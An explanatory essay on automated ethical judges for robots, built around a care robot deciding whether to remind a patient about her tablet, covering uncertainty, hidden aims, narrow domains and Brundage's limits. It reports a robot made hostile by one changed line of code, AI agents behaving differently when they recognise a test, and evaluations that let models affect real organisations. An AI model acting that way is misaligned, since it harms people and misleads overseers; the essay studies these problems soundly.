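3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) − 1 = 6*q* − 4

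Notifying the nurse is still worth 1, so reminding her is better only if *q* is greater than 5/6, or about 0.83. The judge's principle and valuation haven't changed, but it now needs an estimate of *q* to reach a verdict.

Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that their frameworks treat facts as certain, although in real situations some effects are uncertain or unexpected. Nallur notes a related weakness in HERA's hand-written causal models, which an agent can't update with new information.

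A program can instead learn the probabilities from records, as Hammond and Belle's did for blame. But the learned probabilities can be misleading if the program has no information about why the agent acted as it did. Suppose the robot's log covers 100 evenings on which Irene at first refused her tablet, and she was confused on half of them.

| Irene's state | Evenings | Reminders given | Reminders that worked |
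|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 50 | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Clear-headed | 50 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| All evenings | 100 | 50 | 40 (80%) |

On the remaining evenings, the robot called the nurse. A program that reads only the bottom row sets *q* at 0.8, so a reminder is worth 0.8, less than calling the nurse. But the robot gave most of its reminders on the evenings when they were least likely to work. If it had reminded her every evening, the expected success rate would have been (75% + 100%) / 2 = 87.5%. At that rate, a reminder is worth 1.25, which reverses the verdict.

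The program can make this correction only if the log records whether Irene was confused. Without that information, the robot could remind her on randomly chosen evenings and compare the results, but this would be an experiment on a patient. A longer log of the same kind would not help, since 10,000 evenings with the same pattern would give the same wrong answer.

### Features without labels

The verdict for a particular evening depends on whether Irene is confused. A reminder is worth 0.5 if she is and 2 if she isn't, so the robot should call the nurse in the first case and remind her in the second. In the simulation, a variable records her state, but a real robot has a camera and a microphone, and some program must work out from their signals whether she is confused before the judge can look up the value of any action.

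*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* calls this step evidential reasoning and describes it as particularly under-explored. The case studies for the systems it surveys either use very simple methods or supply the facts directly. One of these systems, the "ethical governor" by Ronald Arkin and colleagues, vetoes an autonomous weapon's attack if it would break the laws of war. Its designers assumed that the weapon could tell targets apart accurately, and their test scenarios provided the necessary information in advance.

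Researchers later adapted the governor to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so carers can miss their non-verbal cues and come to treat them worse. The program checks for signs of trouble such as raised voices, translates them into logical statements, and uses rules to choose a response, such as a spoken comment or a gesture. How well this works depends on how reliable the signs are, and a raised voice may mean that someone is hard of hearing rather than angry.

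Even with perfect sensors, a program would still have to decide which facts to look for. In AI research, the frame problem was originally about how to describe what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. The event calculus handles that version with inertial fluents. Philosophers also use the term for the wider problem of how a program can tell which facts are relevant without first examining them all. For example, the colour of Irene's curtains has no bearing on her tablet, but what she drank at breakfast or a phone call about her sister's death might.

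Bonnemains and colleagues accept that no set of facts can be exhaustive, so they include only facts that change as a result of the agent's decision. This keeps descriptions short, but it leaves out relevant facts that stay the same whatever the robot does, such as Irene's allergies or the robot's promise last week not to call the nurse.

One reply to the frame problem is that people don't examine every fact either, so a judge needs only the facts a competent carer would consider. After the event, anyone who thinks a fact was overlooked can add it and rerun the test. This is a reasonable answer for an inquiry with time to hear objections, but it doesn't give the program a way to find the missing fact by itself.

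### Hidden beliefs and aims

Suppose the robot accepts the refusal and Irene misses her dose. It may have done so because it concluded that she understood the risk, or because it was saving its battery. In a simulation, the judge can often read the reason from the robot's memory. Without access to the memory, the judge can't apply the definition of intention or the conditions of double effect that concern the agent's goals, and can't tell which probabilities to use when assigning blame.

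One remedy is to infer aims from behaviour. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tried this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, using two humanoid robots that played a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two positions on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a person and walked towards a button without knowing which was right. The other robot, its assistant, knew the right button and could walk to or point to either one, or do nothing.

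About once a second, the assistant compared the direction of her movement with the direction of each button. It assumed that she was aiming for whichever button her movement pointed towards more closely, and that she would follow any advice it gave. These assumptions were accurate enough for it to stop her whenever she headed for the wrong button. But the method only chooses between two possible aims, so if she had been walking to the door between the buttons, the assistant would still have treated one of the buttons as her aim.

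The experiment also shows how hard it is to judge the assistant. Vanderelst and Winfield changed a single line of its code, the one that determined whose result it tried to improve or worsen.

| Assistant's aim | She heads for the right button | She heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Best result for her | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Best result for itself | Walks to the right button | Walks to the right button |
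| Worst result for her | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

An assistant that does nothing while a person heads for the wrong button may be hostile, broken or slow to react. A judge who has the code can find out which by reading one line, but a judge who has only video would need several trials in which the person heads for the wrong button and several in which they head for the right one. Even then, the judge could mistake a fault that happened to produce the same pattern for hostility.

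For robots, another remedy is an "ethical black box", a recorder that helps investigators reconstruct how the robot reached a decision. People have no such recorder, but one can ask them what they know and want. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* suggests that a home robot might check whether its owner understands the dangers of smoking and, if so, let the owner smoke. Such answers are useful evidence, though people can misremember their reasons or lie about them.

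Vanderelst and Winfield think that modelling people may be the hardest part of building an ethical robot, but they argue that the model needs only enough detail for the robot's job. The nursing robot RIBA, for example, uses a model of the human body to estimate a patient's comfort while lifting her. Such a model may be enough to judge the lift, but it doesn't help explain why Irene refused her tablet.

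### A future with no last state

The simulated evening ends when Irene takes or misses her tablet, but in reality the consequences continue. Nightly reminders may improve her health for months, and they may also lead her to stop keeping track of her own medicine. The utilitarian test adds up the values in the final state, which the real situation doesn't have.

A judge can use a fixed time limit, such as the consequence engine's 10 seconds, but the choice of limit then needs to be justified. It can also record a lost opportunity as a fact about the present. In the drone dilemma, Bonnemains and colleagues recorded the mission goal as either reached or not reached. They later suggested a third value, "compromised", because a drone that destroys itself to block a missile will never complete its mission. Similarly, a judge could distinguish a tablet that Irene hasn't taken yet from one it is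 now too late to take. This shortens the simulation only if someone has foreseen which opportunities can be lost.

A robot that keeps looking a few seconds ahead can also fail because it doesn't commit to a course of action. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes the rule the rescuer followed in the experiments with wheeled robots and a hole. If a person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least unsafe for the person. The researchers told the robot where the hole was.

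In the runs where the rescuer saved neither of two people, it had enough time to save one. But it set off towards one, detected the other, changed course and reached neither in time. Winfield and his colleagues had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule.

A judge that assessed one moment at a time might approve every turn the rescuer made, even though keeping to the first rescue would have saved someone. Testing the whole run would reveal that better plan, which is another reason to judge whole plans. The judge can do this here because the run has a clear end.

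### People who disagree about values

The table of values for Irene assumes that everyone accepts its numbers. She may care more about being left alone than about a single dose, while her daughter may want the nurse to come every time.

In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, written with Dennis and colleagues, Nallur proposes that a machine should store the preferences of the people its decision affects. When ethical principles conflict, the machine would apply the one those people prefer for that kind of case. He gives the example of a robot that lets carers visit an elderly patient by video. A carer may need to check on the patient in the bedroom, where the patient expects privacy. He reports from conversations with medical experts and carers that specific, measurable facts about a case determine which value should come first.

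This makes the robot more predictable, but it doesn't settle disagreements between the people affected. If Irene and her daughter prefer different principles, someone still has to decide whose preference counts, which is the same kind of choice as ranking the principles.

### Narrow domains with approved rules

Many of these problems shrink if the machine has only one kind of job. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have taken this approach for years, mainly in elder care. In Scientific American, they describe a robot that uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take medication.

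In Anderson, Anderson and Anderson's *Towards a principle-based healthcare agent*, a program talks with an ethicist about cases to find out which features of an action matter, how strongly each can be present, and whether there is a duty to increase or reduce it. The system, GenEth, then learns a principle from the ethicist's choices. To compare two actions, it subtracts one's score from the other's for each feature. The principle divides the possible combinations of differences into regions and specifies which action is preferable in each. For example, in one region the preferable action might be much worse for privacy but slightly better for the patient's safety.

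The researchers connected GenEth to a simulator for Nao robots with six possible actions, including charging the battery, reminding a patient about medicine and notifying an overseer. The robot repeatedly compares these actions on features such as harm, respect for autonomy, keeping commitments and its own readiness. It can explain a choice by reporting how the options compared. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) implemented the approach in both a simulated and a real robot.

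A narrow domain restores a short list of actions, a short list of relevant features, and a valuation that at least one expert accepts. It doesn't settle whether a reminder will work or whether Irene is confused. Evidence from practice is also limited. The Andersons and a colleague had earlier built a system to advise nurses about patients who refused treatment, but Nallur reports that they never tested it with users in a real setting.

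Nallur suggests domain-specific ethics as an intermediate step, because people expect different behaviour from a vehicle than from a care robot. He also warns that rules fail in situations their designer didn't anticipate. A robot that has rules only for medicine and batteries has no rule for a kitchen fire, so a judge restricted to one domain needs a way to detect when a case falls outside it.

### Features that count both ways

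Moral particularists would doubt the rules even inside the domain, because they hold that a feature that favours an act in one situation can count against it in another. Irene's request for something is normally a reason to do it. But if she asks for a second dose because she has forgotten the first, the request may be a sign that the robot should refuse. Similarly, Bonnemains and colleagues write that reporting a criminal is likely to be judged differently from reporting someone in 1945.

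GenEth can accommodate part of this objection. Its principle has different regions, so privacy can matter a great deal in one case and hardly at all in another. But each feature comes with a fixed duty either to increase it or to reduce it, and a particularist would object that the right direction can change from case to case.

Defenders of rules can reply by describing the feature more precisely. Perhaps the robot should respect a choice that Irene understands, rather than any request she makes. They can also list the exceptions. Bonnemains and colleagues discuss a system that orders traffic norms by context, so that a minimum speed of 80 km/h on a motorway gives way to a maximum of 30 km/h on black ice. Particularists answer that the new rules will have exceptions too. The list of exceptions in a care home may never be complete, but the rules can still be useful if new exceptions are rare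 and a person handles them.

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, similarly concludes that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence but may be feasible as moral agents in restricted areas of public morality, where moral sensitivity plays a smaller role. On this view, an automated judge is more likely to succeed at assessing queue-jumping at a clinic than tactlessness at Irene's bedside.

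### What "harm" and "respect" mean

A program can calculate harm only after someone has defined it. In the shell game, Vanderelst and Winfield scored the result for each player as

*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

where *d* is the player's final distance from the wrong button. A player standing on that button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away scores almost 1. The formula works well as long as the wrong button is the only danger. If the assistant knocked her over a metre from the button, her score would still be almost 1.

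"Respect" is harder to define because it may not correspond to any physical result. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that simulating actions can effectively predict collisions but not threats to a person's free will and autonomy. Irene might take the same tablet at the same time after a kind question or a condescending one, and a simulation that records only when she takes which tablet would treat the two questions alike.

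Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu automated the doctrine of double effect. In their part of the paper by Nallur and colleagues, they argue that explicit definitions are unavoidable. They say that calling a machine-learned process "unfair" is incoherent without a stated definition of fairness that a significant share of professional ethicists accept. They conclude that machine learning alone can't provide machine ethics.

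Their requirement seems too strict as an account of how people use the word. Children complain of unfairness long before they can define it, and other people often agree with them. But the requirement is useful for a judge, because without a definition nobody can tell whether a disputed verdict is a mistake or reflects a different understanding of the word. Where no definition is available, labels from several annotators can at least show how far people agree.

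Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a flawed understanding of what ethics is. One can accept this and still use a program that outputs "This act fails the do-no-harm test under this valuation", since the program doesn't need to understand morality to produce that result. His objection is stronger when people treat the output as a moral judgement that no human needs to take responsibility for.

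### Richer simulated worlds

Developers can test agents in a simulated society before moving from a three-action simulation to a care home. Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, built what they call a digital terrarium, in which many agents compete for resources on a grid. They based it on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation whose agents are greedy by default, and replaced that greed with one of three ethical theories. Utilitarian agents consider everyone an action affects, egoists consider only themselves, and altruists consider only others.

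Utilitarian societies were more than twice as likely to survive as the others and gathered three times as many resources. Their members also lived longer and happier lives. Societies whose agents were more than 80% selfish often died out, and completely selfless societies were also unstable. When the researchers mixed egoists with utilitarians, societies began to do well once at least 40% of the agents were utilitarian.

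These results don't show that utilitarianism is correct, because the researchers measured success by survival, wealth, lifespan and happiness, which utilitarians already value. The researchers also assume that many aspects of ethical behaviour are computable, and say they don't test this rigorously. The terrarium does offer a way to study consequences that emerge from many agents' choices over a long period, which a table of three actions can't show.

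A world of this kind could also test a judge under more realistic conditions. The developer could hide the agents' aims, the labels or some of the possible actions from the judge, while keeping the full record as an answer key. The drop in accuracy would show how much the judge relied on each piece of information. It still might not predict the drop in a real care home. Even moving the same dilemma from a short text to a video game changed what most of the language models in *ABHBench* did.

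### Simulations that are not closed

A simulation may also be less closed than its specification implies, as two findings about AI agents from 2025 and 2026 illustrate. The first is that models may act differently when they recognise a test. The description of Irene's simulated home includes variables for her tablet and her mood, but none for whether the robot's program has detected that she is simulated. If it has, a judge may assess the simulated evening correctly and still give a misleading idea of how the robot would treat a real patient.

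The other finding is that an agent's actions can have effects outside the simulation. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models affect real organisations. The description Π is supposed to include every effect of every action, so it is incomplete if an agent's commands can reach outside systems. A judge that reads only the simulator's variables will miss any harm done there.

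Developers therefore need to check the environment as well as the agent. They can block and log outgoing connections, and compare how the agent behaves when the signs of a test are obvious and when they are faint. Neither check is conclusive, because the agent may notice a sign that the developers missed, and a log covers only the connections that someone thought to monitor.

### Brundage's limits

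Brundage (2014) anticipated many of these difficulties in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*. He argued that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society.

Brundage treated computation informally, according to Stenseke, who has since supplied the formal results on intractable and undecidable problems. In general, these results support Brundage's claim about guarantees, but they don't support it for small, finite worlds.

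Narrow domains and formal proofs partly address the complexity of the world, although a proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as a hole in the floor. The problem that Brundage traced to the nature of ethics remains open, because none of the methods for checking verdicts can establish which principle is right.

The shell game strengthens his argument about society. The changed line of code turned a helpful assistant into a hostile one that used the same predictions about the person to make her lose. Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring robots to confirm their ethical rules with a secure server and shutting down any that failed. They thought this was feasible but doubted it would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation.

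In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues find good initial reasons to pursue the field but also risks to manage. An automated judge carries the same risk as the assistant. If someone reversed the sign of every number in *u*, a utilitarian judge would approve the worst available plan without making any calculation errors.
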